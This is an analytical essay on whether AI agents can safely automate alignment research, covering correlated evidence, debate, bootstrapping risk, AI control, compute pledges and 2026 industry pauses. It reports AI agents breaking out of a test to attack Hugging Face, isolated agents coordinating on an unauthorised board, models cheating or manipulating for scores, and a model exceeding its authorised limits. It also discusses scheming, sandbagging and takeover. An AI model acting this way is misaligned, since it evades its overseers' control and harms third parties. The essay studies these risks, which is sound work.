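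Another 90 reassuring papers based on the same theory would lower the risk only from 9.2% to 9.1%. But if five of the original ten papers relied on one theory and five on another, and each theory independently had a 10% chance of being false, the risk would be about 1.6%. Agents can easily produce the extra 90 papers, but a second independent line of evidence may require a new idea.

The result also depends on how often a safe model passes the tests. Suppose that, if the theory is true, a safe model gets a reassuring result 80% of the time and a misaligned one 40%. Each reassuring result still favours safety by two to one. But even a safe model would pass all ten tests only about 11% of the time, so a perfect record suggests that something is wrong with the tests. The probability that the theory is false is then about 67%, and the risk is 34%.

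A developer that knew about the shared theory could do this calculation and decide not to deploy the model. But it might not know, because agents running on the same model may share blind spots, human reviewers share biases, and research groups copy one another's methods. Comparing papers two at a time may not reveal the problem, because a group of papers can be dependent even when no two of them are. For example, if two people each toss a coin, we can't infer from one result either the other result or whether the two match, but we can work out any one of these three facts from the other two.

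The pattern can also change suddenly. Many studies might assume that a model can't interfere with its own training. If the next model could, those studies would all become unreliable at once.

Bowkis and colleagues consider having an agent pick out a few key papers, so that people have fewer connections to understand. The developer would then depend on the agent's judgement about which papers mattered. They also suggest mapping how pieces of evidence depend on each other with Bayesian belief networks, a type of diagram used in safety engineering, but such a map can include only the connections someone has thought of.

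### Debate and other help for reviewers

Reviewers could get help from scalable oversight. In one proposed method, debate, two AI systems argue about whether a piece of work is correct while a person judges. Suppose one system presents a proof with 1,000 steps and the other claims that step 612 is false. The two then argue about that step alone, so the judge only needs to understand that step. Other methods break the work into smaller questions from the start and have people, or AIs trained to imitate them, answer each one.

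Debate suits a proof because one false step invalidates it. An OSA is harder to break into parts that can be judged separately. A judge who examined the ten papers one at a time might correctly find nothing wrong with any of them and still put the risk at 0.1% instead of 9%. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing scalable oversight methods have no satisfactory way to combine uncertain answers that depend on each other.

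Some of the smaller questions will also be fuzzy. For example, a judge might have to decide how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the model being assessed, and experts could disagree. Bowkis and colleagues think breaking up the work is still useful if each question is easier to judge than the whole. They leave open how often that is true in alignment research.

To take an extreme case, Carlsmith doubts that a large team of average workers from Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided the work into small tasks and listened to AIs debate the research. Human string theorists might likewise be unable to evaluate superhuman string theory. He expects dividing the work and using AI debate to be much more effective for research at the level of the best human experts.

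Early evidence is mixed. In OpenAI's earlier test, a model's criticisms helped people find flaws in summaries, but summaries are far easier to judge than an OSA. Carlsmith also cites a 2020 experiment by the research organisation Ought, in which splitting up coding tasks was less efficient than having one person do them.

### Automating empirical research first

Carlsmith proposes that developers first automate research that people can check by experiment, then use it to improve their methods for judging conceptual research. AI agents already do well on some alignment problems where results can be scored, but Carlsmith wants them to match the best human experts across empirical alignment research.

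Agents could then run many experiments on oversight itself. In one of his examples, developers keep recent string theory results out of a model's training data. Physicists from other fields, who can't judge string theory well on their own, try to use the model to reproduce those results. The developers already know the right answers, so they can see which oversight methods work.

It is harder to find right answers in conceptual research, but Carlsmith suggests several substitutes:

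- Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether an oversight method helps people find them.
- They could train a model only on information up to a certain date and ask it to forecast later events, which the researchers already know about.
- They could build a simulated civilisation, have AIs predict its future, and then run the simulation to see who was right.

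All these tests have answers that researchers can look up or calculate. Someone still has to judge whether a method that works on them will also work on a strategy for aligning superintelligence, and that judgement is itself fuzzy. But the experiments could provide useful evidence. If an oversight method failed to help people find planted errors in philosophy, a developer would have good reason not to trust it with an OSA.

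Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that building an AI as good as the best human alignment researchers won't require major conceptual advances that people can't test. He compares this to physics, where a developer wouldn't necessarily need to do much new physics to build an AI that could do it. The analogy is less helpful for checking the AI's work, because physicists could test many of a physics AI's theories by experiment.

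He also accepts that the case for trusting such an AI would be partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He notes in a footnote that safety cases in nuclear energy and aerospace need this too. He expects people to do enough of this work themselves, but Bowkis and colleagues think people will make systematic errors when they do it. If they are right, automating empirical research could give developers much more evidence but still leave them with a badly wrong estimate of risk.

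### Training agents to judge well

Another way to deal with fuzzy tasks is to train agents to do them reliably, so that less depends on human reviewers. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods will make this possible.

Carlsmith uses physics problems at three levels of difficulty to explain how researchers could test such a method. People can check answers at levels 1 and 2 but not at level 3. The researchers train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2. If it does well, they have some evidence that it will also do well on level 3. The evidence is weaker if level 3 requires a different kind of reasoning. A scheming model could also behave well at level 2 because people can check its answers there.

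Bowkis and colleagues give an example of a similar problem in alignment. Developers want an agent that can design an experiment to reveal whether a model is honest. They can't reliably score such designs, so they train the agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests. But if those tests don't measure honesty, the agent may just become very good at predicting the results of flawed tests. To find out whether it has also learned to design good ones, the developers have to judge its designs, which they can't do reliably.

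Some people expect training on a growing range of checkable tasks to give models good judgement on other tasks. Models are already good at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but Bowkis and colleagues don't find this reassuring, because people can usually recognise good writing and developers can therefore train models directly on human feedback about it. A model's skill at writing is therefore weak evidence of how well it will do on tasks where human feedback is unreliable.

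They see two possible solutions. Researchers could learn enough about how models generalise to predict when training on one task will produce good work on another. Or they could improve oversight enough to check the work directly.

Irving has since taken up the first of these at Resolution, which launched under the name Sequent. In *Sequent*, Irving, Alex HT and colleagues write that AI companies' experimental programmes are unlikely to give anyone confidence in advance that training a superintelligence will go well. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 461* that the organisation considers most leading companies' approach to alignment "essentially reactive". Resolution wants principled reasons to expect a model that behaves well in training and tests to also behave well on large, long tasks in the outside world. A good theory would reduce the need to judge every result separately, though reviewers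 would first have to decide whether the theory was right.

Bowkis and colleagues also suggest ways to make the evidence easier to review. For example, an agent could periodically condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check. Researchers would score these new studies by testing how well another agent could predict the conclusions of the original research from them alone. But if the original studies shared an error, a perfect condensed version would reproduce it.

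Another proposal is to measure how often reviewers miss errors. One team would have an agent hide mistakes in a collection of research papers, and another team would look for them with AI assistance. If the second team found 95 of 100 planted mistakes, the developer would know that its reviewers miss about 5% of errors of that kind. But reviewers could miss a much larger share of an agent's unintentional errors, because the first team can plant only mistakes that it or its agent recognises.

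## Whether the AI researcher can be trusted before alignment is solved

All these checks work better if the agent that did the research isn't trying to mislead the people checking it. An agent with goals of its own might deliberately do worse research than it could. The plan's fourth premise is therefore that developers can trust the research agents before anyone has solved alignment. Critics reply that developers can't trust an AI until they know how to align it, which is what the research is meant to find out.

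### The charge of circularity

In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce* (2023), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, objected to OpenAI's plan for a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher. He welcomed the money and OpenAI's admission that it had no solution. But he argued that alignment research draws on general skills and knowledge, so a system that could do it as well as people would be a general AI, able to do capabilities research too. OpenAI would therefore have to align a powerful general AI before it had any help from one.

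OpenAI would also have to build a system within a narrow range of ability. A system below human level would not be useful, and OpenAI might be unable to align one well above it, perhaps without realising. Zvi doubted that "human-level" describes a real stage of development, since AI systems have different strengths from people.

He also worried because he expected such a researcher to become superhuman at spotting problems that resemble earlier ones but remain worse than people at spotting new kinds.

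*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* argues that AI systems will be able to help with capabilities research long before they can help with alignment, and that by the time they can help with alignment, they may not be willing to. The agents' success with ten known alignment failures counts against part of this argument, although work that has a score is more like capabilities research than most alignment work is.

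### Why the first researcher might be easier to align

The plan is circular only if the AI researcher needs the same kind of alignment as a superintelligence. Leike thought in 2022 that the researcher would need much less, and Carlsmith develops this reply in his case for the alignment MVP.

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out how to build it by themselves, or they could first build an alignment MVP and work it out together. If people can do this alone, they can also build an MVP, because aligning a human-level researcher is no harder than aligning a superintelligence. But people might be able to align a human-level researcher and nothing smarter, in which case only the MVP route would work.

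Replying to a comment on the essay, Carlsmith listed reasons to expect a superintelligence to be harder to align. He thinks it would be more likely to scheme, better able to interfere with developers' tests and inspection tools, harder to supervise or restrict, and able to come up with strategies that nobody had thought of. *Success without dignity* calls the easier task of getting to the first very powerful, roughly human-level AI systems that are also safe the "initial alignment problem".

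OpenAI's 2022 plan left open whether AI would be useful for alignment research before it was too dangerous to use. Carlsmith is fairly hopeful that it will be. He expects any AI that could take control from people to be capable of top-level alignment research too, partly because a rogue AI would probably have to solve alignment for itself. He concludes that somebody will probably have a capable enough AI researcher for at least a while before anyone loses control. A commenter disagreed, suggesting that a million fast-thinking AIs with Stalin's abilities would be more likely to succeed at seizing power than at alignment research. Carlsmith accepted that AI might pass through such a stage but didn't consider it the main case.

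If the commenter is right, developers will have to handle dangerous systems for some time without getting much alignment research from them. On Carlsmith's view, a cautious developer can instead stop at the useful stage, as the developers in Finnveden's calculation did. The developer would need to trust only one generation of AI while its lead over other developers lasted.

### Whether the hard part has only moved

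Another commenter on *Can we safely automate alignment research?* suspected an unintentional "shell game" over which alignment work happens before the MVP exists and which happens after. Carlsmith distinguishes building an MVP from "hand-off", the point at which people no longer play a meaningful part in keeping the research safe or sound. The commenter objected that if people still have to take part, developers can't quickly turn large amounts of compute into large amounts of research. The essay also suggests that AIs could do limited tasks with short-term goals, whereas a top human researcher must be able to tell whether all the pieces form a workable plan.

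An AI assistant that runs experiments for people to interpret may be fairly easy to trust, but people still do the hardest thinking, so adding compute only produces more experiments. A system that sets the research agenda, interprets the results and decides what to do next could replace those people. But it could do far more damage if it were misaligned, so developers would need much stronger reasons to trust it. A defence of automated alignment research can't assume both the low risk of the first system and the output of the second.

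Carlsmith replied that his analysis would change little if readers took the MVP to be an AI ready for hand-off, able to make and pursue long-term plans. He also argued that people can stay involved without slowing the research down if they review the work as it appears and step in only when they find a problem. He added that judging a long-term plan doesn't require long-term goals, giving the example of someone who assesses a plan in five minutes in return for a piece of candy.

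His first answer is the right way to avoid just moving the alignment problem elsewhere, but it makes the initial problem harder than in Leike's 2022 version. Leike's first system could have worked in isolation from the outside world, whereas an AI ready for hand-off would have to make decisions without anyone checking them first.

Some critics argue that safely automating enough hard alignment research would take as much human thought as solving alignment directly, which would make the plan pointless. This claim is too strong in general, because people can often check work in less time than it took to produce, but it is more plausible for research that people can't reliably judge.

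### Bootstrapping as an induction

Mathematicians use induction to prove that a statement is true of every whole number from 1 upwards. They prove it for 1, the base case. Then they prove that if it is true of any number, it is also true of the next, which is the inductive step. Bootstrapping has the same structure:

- **Base case:** existing techniques make the first AI researcher trustworthy enough to work on alignment.
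- **Step:** if one generation of AI is trustworthy enough, its research, with help from people, makes the next generation trustworthy enough too.

If both are true, developers can reach an aligned superintelligence without ever having to align a system much more capable than their AI researchers.

A mathematician proves the step for every number at once, but a developer has to try it one generation at a time. Claude Sonnet 5's work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 was a single step between two models of almost equal ability. A step between two superhuman models might depend on things this experiment didn't involve.

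Zvi compared bootstrapping, in which each AI aligns the next, to a game of telephone, where a message gets more garbled each time it is passed on. He expected flaws to carry over and get worse, because each system would be less capable than the one it was aligning. The idea that the first AI researcher needs only "good enough" alignment seemed wrong to him, because later generations would somehow have to recover whatever alignment the early ones had lost.

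### How errors add up

Suppose superintelligence is 20 generations away, and each generation has a 98% chance of being trustworthy enough. If failures are independent, the chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.98²⁰ ≈ 67%

The table gives the result for other numbers.

| Chance of success at each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 98% | 90% | 82% | 67% |
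| 99.5% | 98% | 95% | 90% |

A developer that wanted a 90% chance of getting through all 20 steps would therefore need each step to be about 99.5% reliable. None of these percentages was measured, and the real chance could be higher or lower for several reasons.

Dividing the same progress into smaller steps helps if the risk of each step falls faster than its size. If halving each step only halves its risk, the total danger barely changes, since 20 steps with a 2% risk each are almost exactly as dangerous as ten with a 4% risk each. If halving each step cut its risk from 4% to 1%, the chance of getting through all the steps successfully would rise from 66% to 82%.

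Developers can also repair failures they notice in time. If each step fails 2% of the time, but the developer catches and fixes three-quarters of those failures, only 0.5% of steps fail permanently, and the chance of completing all 20 rises from 67% to 90%. This is the most important argument for optimism about bootstrapping. Leike made a version of it when he told Transformer that developers can improve their safeguards incrementally along with their models.

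But some steps may be riskier than others. According to Transformer, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks problems are particularly likely when AI systems become more powerful than people, because the systems will have many more ways to act, including ways to hide what they are doing. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, also expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability. If the first 15 steps were each 99.9% reliable and the last five only 90%, the chance that all 20 would succeed would be about 58%, and a developer would probably see 15 successes in a row before reaching the riskier steps.

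Failures may also share a cause. If all 20 generations depend on the same alignment method and succeed or fail together, the chance of success is 98% instead of 67%. But a developer would find it much harder to know that the figure was 98%, because a run of successes would provide little evidence about the shared assumption, as with the ten papers that shared a theory.

These calculations treat each generation as either trustworthy or not, whereas Zvi's comparison with the game of telephone is about flaws that build up. Suppose each generation adds two new flaws to those it inherits. If its predecessor's research removes half of the inherited flaws, the total never goes above four. If the research removes none, there are 40 flaws after 20 generations. If the inherited flaws instead grow by 20% each generation, because flawed researchers do worse alignment work, there are about 373. Bootstrapping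 works best if more capable researchers find mistakes that earlier ones missed, and fails badly if they make those mistakes worse. Anthropic's experiment covered only one generation, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

Speed makes every step riskier. Situational Awareness' *IIIc. Superalignment* is optimistic about alignment overall and predicts that millions of automated researchers will do much of the work. But it warns that AI might go from human-level to superhuman in less than a year, which would require extreme competence from the people in charge. Twenty generations in a year would leave about 18 days to train each one, test it and decide whether to trust it.

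### What developers would need to know before hand-off

Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* considers what would have to be true before people defer to AIs, by which it means letting them do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage other risks and make strategic decisions. The AIs must not be scheming, and they must be sufficiently aligned and effective at the tasks that matter most, such as aligning the next generation, buying more time for alignment work and making good strategic decisions.

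Until alignment is solved, developers can rely partly on control, which means restricting and monitoring an AI so that it can't do serious harm even if it is misaligned. Redwood Research expects control to become infeasible once systems are capable enough, so it recommends deferring to AIs that are only slightly more capable than is needed to automate safety research and strategy. More capable AIs would work faster, but a mistake about their motives would be more dangerous.

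Carlsmith describes three ways to get alignment research despite the risk of scheming. Scheming might not arise in the AIs that developers want to use, or developers might detect and prevent it. Otherwise, they would have to get good research out of AIs that were scheming, which he finds "quite scary". The last option avoids the circularity because it doesn't require a trustworthy AI, but it depends heavily on people being able to judge the research.

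Good behaviour in tests is limited evidence even if the model isn't scheming. If a model behaves well in all of 1,000 independent trials, a standard statistical rule puts its rate of bad behaviour below about 3 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If a company then gave one similar task to each of 30,000 agents, up to about 90 of them could misbehave. This estimate also assumes that the real tasks resemble the trials, but after hand-off the agents would be making decisions that nobody had given them before.

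Developers must also find out whether the AIs are good at alignment research. In November 2026, Zvi noted in *AI #194* that GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's leading model, underperformed on safety research tasks. A low score might mean only that a model lacks the skill, but a developer would need to rule out that it wasn't trying. Bowkis and colleagues argue that even a willing and capable agent could mislead people through errors that nobody noticed.

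### How trustworthy models were in 2026

Transformer reports that David Dalrymple finds current models more aligned than he had anticipated, and that Greenblatt thinks basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected. Together with the progress against agentic misalignment that Leike described, this supports the base case of the induction, since the first AI researchers will probably be more like today's models than like a superintelligence.

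The most serious evidence against the base case comes from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, METR found in its *Brief independent investigation* that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the test would be scored.

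OpenAI was slow to discover what had happened. Its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If a generation of AI lasted only 18 days, a week's delay would take up much of the time available to notice and repair a failure.

The attack is also relevant to Carlsmith's disagreement with the commenter who mentioned Stalin. Agents could break into a company in July, yet the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested around that time couldn't write an acceptable paper on an open-ended question. The two groups of agents had different tasks and did not all run on the same model, and breaking into one company is far less than taking control of a country. Still, agents seem to have gained some dangerous abilities before the research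 skills the plan needs.

Paul Christiano used the incident in three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026. He now sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he was speaking for himself. Christiano argued that current training produces models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly instead of stopping. He thought the attack had followed almost the same course as an attempted AI takeover would, differing mainly in that the agents didn't treat people as obstacles and didn't aim to take over completely.

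Zvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, agreed that a very capable system might take over the process that grades it and then seize more power to protect its position. But he listed several ways this could end better. The AI might get its reward and lose interest in further control, or decide the plan was too risky. People might also notice the problem in time to fix it.

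A desire for high scores would be a serious fault in an automated alignment researcher even if it never led to a takeover. The score might be a benchmark result or the approval of human reviewers. An agent that cared mostly about approval would have a reason to produce a convincing safety assessment whether or not the next model was safe, so developers would have good grounds for doubting its work.

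The case of GPT-6.1 Astra can support either side. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had cancelled the model's planned October release after tests in which it didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do. OpenAI caught the fault before release, which is how step-by-step development is supposed to work. But staying within authorised limits is one of the first things a developer would need from an AI researcher, and OpenAI's newest model couldn't do it reliably. Zvi reported in *AI #195* that OpenAI had released two successors, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, by November. Their release means OpenAI considered them safe enough to sell, which is a lower standard than being safe enough to align the next generation with little supervision.

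Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, describes how much we can infer from the good behaviour of current models as an important point of dispute between the forecasters Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil. Current AIs mostly seem "pretty nice", but future ones could greatly outnumber people and outthink them. Hubinger's concern also applies, since models that behave well only where people can check them may not continue to do so.

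Christiano expects people to rely increasingly on AI to review other AI, because large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) notes that this will create further difficulties, since AI systems can obscure what they are doing. In an earlier BetaKit article, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*, he predicted that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which he helped to invent, "will probably break down at some point".

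In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano thinks better scoring and fixes for reward hacking will help for the next few generations of models. That is more encouraging for the first steps of bootstrapping than for the later ones. He gives no single current approach better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will find a solution while they are rapidly improving AI itself.

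Developers can improve those odds by trying several approaches. If three approaches each had a 40% chance of success and were independent, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 78%. But if all three depend on AI researchers that turn out to be untrustworthy, they could fail together. Christiano's organisation, the Alignment Research Center, is working on a theoretical alternative in case today's methods fail completely, and he puts the alternative's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%.

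## Whether developers would pay for the research in time

The plan's fifth premise is that developers will pay for alignment research early enough to use the results. Knowing the price of a researcher-hour lets a developer budget for the research. But even a developer that has agents it trusts and enough money to run them might give them other work, or use its chips for something else. OpenAI faced this choice after it promised compute to its Superalignment team in 2023.

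### What became of OpenAI's 20% pledge

OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". In May 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in Fortune, in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, that the team's compute had never come close to that level, according to about half a dozen people familiar with its work.

OpenAI allocated its chips in a budget it reassessed every quarter, and researchers could request "flex" compute for projects that came up between budgets. According to Kahn's sources, the team's regular allocation was far below 20%, and senior managers routinely turned down its flex requests. The team still published its first weak-to-strong experiments in December 2023, but one source said the shortage held back its more ambitious ideas.

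The wording of the pledge made it hard to enforce. One source said OpenAI never told the team how it would calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% in each year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the promised compute in the fourth. Under the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing by May 2024 and still claimed to be keeping its promise.

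Sutskever and Leike both left that month. Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its remaining members, about 25 people, to other work.

Most of Kahn's sources said the team's compute shortage grew worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to fire Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who soon returned. One said the team had been short of compute from the start. The sources also thought Sutskever was the only member of the team with enough influence to get it more. All of them spoke anonymously, and OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment, so outsiders can't check the amounts. But if the sources are right, a four-year research programme depended on one executive's standing in the company.

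Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did reply to Leike in public. They thanked him and said safety work had to keep up with each new model, but they put much more emphasis on testing models under development than on theories about how to make future ones safe. In August 2024, Altman wrote that OpenAI was committed to giving "at least 20% of the computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company". He presented this as the promise of July 2023, but it was a different one. The original pledge was for work on superintelligence, while "safety efforts" could include testing and filtering current products. (Windows Central's *Sam Altman re-prioritizes safety processes at OpenAI*, which reproduced the post, turned "at least 20%" into "up to 20%".)

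### Why the pledge would have shrunk anyway

OpenAI promised a share of the compute it had secured by July 2023, so the promised amount would stay fixed as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of compute that summer and tripled its total every year. The tripling is an assumption, not OpenAI's figure, but it is close to the 3.3-fold annual growth that Cunningham and colleagues cite for the world's AI chips. The table shows the team's share of the total under two readings of the pledge.

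| Summer | Total compute | Team's share with 20 units | Team's share with 5 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 100 | 20% | 5% |
| 2024 | 300 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| 2025 | 900 | 2.2% | 0.6% |
| 2026 | 2,700 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| 2027 | 8,100 | 0.25% | 0.06% |

Even on the more generous reading, the team would have only 0.25% of OpenAI's compute by the summer of 2027, the company's deadline for solving the core technical problems. If compute only doubled each year, the share would be 1.25%.

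A small share might still be enough. If solving alignment takes a fixed number of researcher-hours, 20 units of compute provide the same amount of work however OpenAI uses the other 8,080. But a team that has to test its methods on leading models needs more compute as those models grow. The models would also become more capable much faster than before, while the compute for aligning them stayed at its 2023 level. A company can avoid this by promising a share of whatever compute it has each year.

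### How much alignment gets now

Mint's figure of about 12% for safety work at Anthropic is the closest to a measured share, but Scripps News' *AI is now building its own successor* reports that 6% to 12% of computing resources, depending on the task, go to safety monitoring. Monitoring shows a company what its agents are doing now, so a company could use 12% of its compute for monitoring without learning anything about how to align its next model.

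Staff numbers are no clearer. Glass.ai, a business intelligence firm, searched LinkedIn, company websites and news articles for full-time safety staff for Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, published in March 2026. It found 373 at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, or about 3% of their combined workforce of more than 11,000, even though it counted security work and protecting users' mental health as safety. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own figure.

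Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had since transferred dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was transferring more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. The first group came mainly from the teams that train and run its models. The transfers are stronger evidence than new hiring would be that Anthropic is willing to put resources into this work, because they take away some of the people who make its models more capable. Glass.ai had counted 119 safety staff at the company, so the transfers may have roughly doubled that number, though many of these people will work on security.

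David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports until he resigned in the autumn of 2026, doubts that a shortage of resources is the main obstacle. Zvi quotes him as calling alignment a science problem rather than an engineering one, because "we don't know how" to do it. Supporters of the bet could agree and still want to spend the money, since they think AI agents can do the science. But a company could also use his argument to justify spending little, because nobody can say what a bigger budget would achieve.

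### The other work the agents could do

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index estimates how much of the company's AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes a task from a general instruction to a finished result while a person mostly reviews and approves. Scripps News reports that this share rose from effectively zero in February 2026 to 26% by September, and that Claude plays some part in 90% of the work. *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* (Constantin, 2026) reports that agents at OpenAI were doing 3.1 days of work for every day a person worked. Both figures cover AI research as a whole, so neither measures how much of this labour goes to alignment.

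A company has strong reasons to put most of its compute into capabilities, where progress is easier to see and the company can sell the improved model. An agent working on scalable oversight might go a month without producing anything the company could measure.

Agents could speed up alignment research and still leave it further behind capabilities research. Suppose that, without agents, a company would need 12 months to build a dangerous model and 12 months to learn how to align it. If agents make capabilities research three times as fast and alignment research one and a half times as fast, the model will be ready in four months, but the company will need eight to learn how to align it. Before it can safely use the model, the company must either move agents from capabilities to alignment or leave the model unused for four months, and it would lose sales either way.

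Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and could reduce its revenue, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. The company listed on 19 November 2026 and raised $81 billion, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, so it now has public shareholders who may object to such measures. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced a delay to its next model, but Tech Trenches points out that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

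### Lead time is the real budget

If one developer pauses development to work on alignment and its rivals don't, they will catch up. They can then build the dangerous model themselves, whether or not anyone has solved alignment. A cautious developer acting alone therefore has only the months of its lead in which to do the research, however much money it has.

Those leads are short. Amodei thinks leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, WPXI reports. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimated in September that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*.

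A developer could still do a lot of research in a few months. On the corrected version of the 2023 estimate, each month of lead would allow 166 million researcher-hours, or about 500 million in three months. Anthropic's 30,000 agents would do 65 million agent-hours in the same three months. Both totals assume that the developer takes every agent off other work, which no developer has done.

A developer can also lose its lead at once if a rival steals its model, so it needs security to keep time for alignment research. Mathur reports that Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Faster research also shortens a lead. If every company starts to improve its models twice as fast, as METR estimates Anthropic has over the past year, rivals can close a six-month gap in three months. The leader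 can then do as much alignment work as before only if its agents have also doubled the speed of that work.

Developers can get more time by stopping together. If a company with a three-month lead stops alone for three months, it loses that lead. If its competitor stops too, both get three months for alignment and the lead stays the same. But each needs some way to check that the other has stopped, and a third company that keeps training can overtake them both. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, raised a similar concern about competition in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026). She said all the companies want to do this the right way, but questioned whether the public could trust them to with "a competitor breathing down their neck".

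How early developers would need to fund the research depends on forecasts that differ widely. Zvi reports that after METR published its estimate in November, Kokotajlo's baseline was for AI to begin improving itself explosively in 2027, while Christiano saw a material risk of an AI takeover within six to twelve months. Zvi takes both possibilities seriously but thinks many people have revised their forecasts too far. If either forecast is right, developers may get little time beyond their existing lead.

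### The pauses of 2026

Developers slowed down several times in 2026. In August, OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. In late September, it paused the training of its latest models after its agents again reached the internet and accessed computers they weren't supposed to. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an interview in MIT Technology Review, reports that OpenAI would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. The company said it had paused like this before and would probably do so again. By November it was releasing new models again.

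These pauses show that a developer will accept some delay after something goes wrong. They are weaker evidence about whether it will pay for research in advance. Much of the work after a break-out is containment, such as closing the route the agents used, and a company can do that without learning how to align a more capable model.

Anthropic's delay was different because it didn't follow an incident. On 30 November 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic had taken on its own. The company has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account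 of the announcement.

Six weeks would use up half of a company's three-month lead. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic had probably already given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding back its Mythos model from February to June.

The blog Tech Trenches is sceptical of the new delay because nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or can confirm when training starts. The prospectus, filed on 26 October, already mentioned a delay of more than a month. The blog accepts that Anthropic moved something, since false statements in a prospectus carry legal risk, but Anthropic alone will decide when its security and alignment are good enough.

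Anthropic's wider record is also mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Zvi relays complaints from Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company's draft AI bill. They include $500 billion of compute deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and a new safety policy that dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop on its own if it couldn't show that the risks were under control. Amodei answered by listing expensive choices the company had made, including delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Anthropic is evidently willing to accept some expense for safety, though it no longer promises in advance to accept whatever expense safety requires.

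### Proposals to buy more time

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei had made the general case for slowing down. He wrote that doing so made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous ones. He compared it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought current models offer an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

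He proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, which would also let the evaluators check whether a promised delay was real. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman endorsed the idea the same day and said OpenAI would take the first step too. WVIA's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reports that he also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, citing safety.

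The November essay added a rule that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research on making future models more capable. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, a period that a qualified agency could extend.

This proposal fits the bet best because it gives alignment research first use of the best model available. If 30,000 agents running the new model worked only on alignment, they would do about 10 million agent-hours of work in 14 days and between 43 and 65 million in 60 to 90 days. But the rule doesn't require Anthropic to use the model that way. Anthropic could give the new model to customers while older models continued the capabilities research. It also decides which research counts as safety work, and safety and capabilities research overlap.

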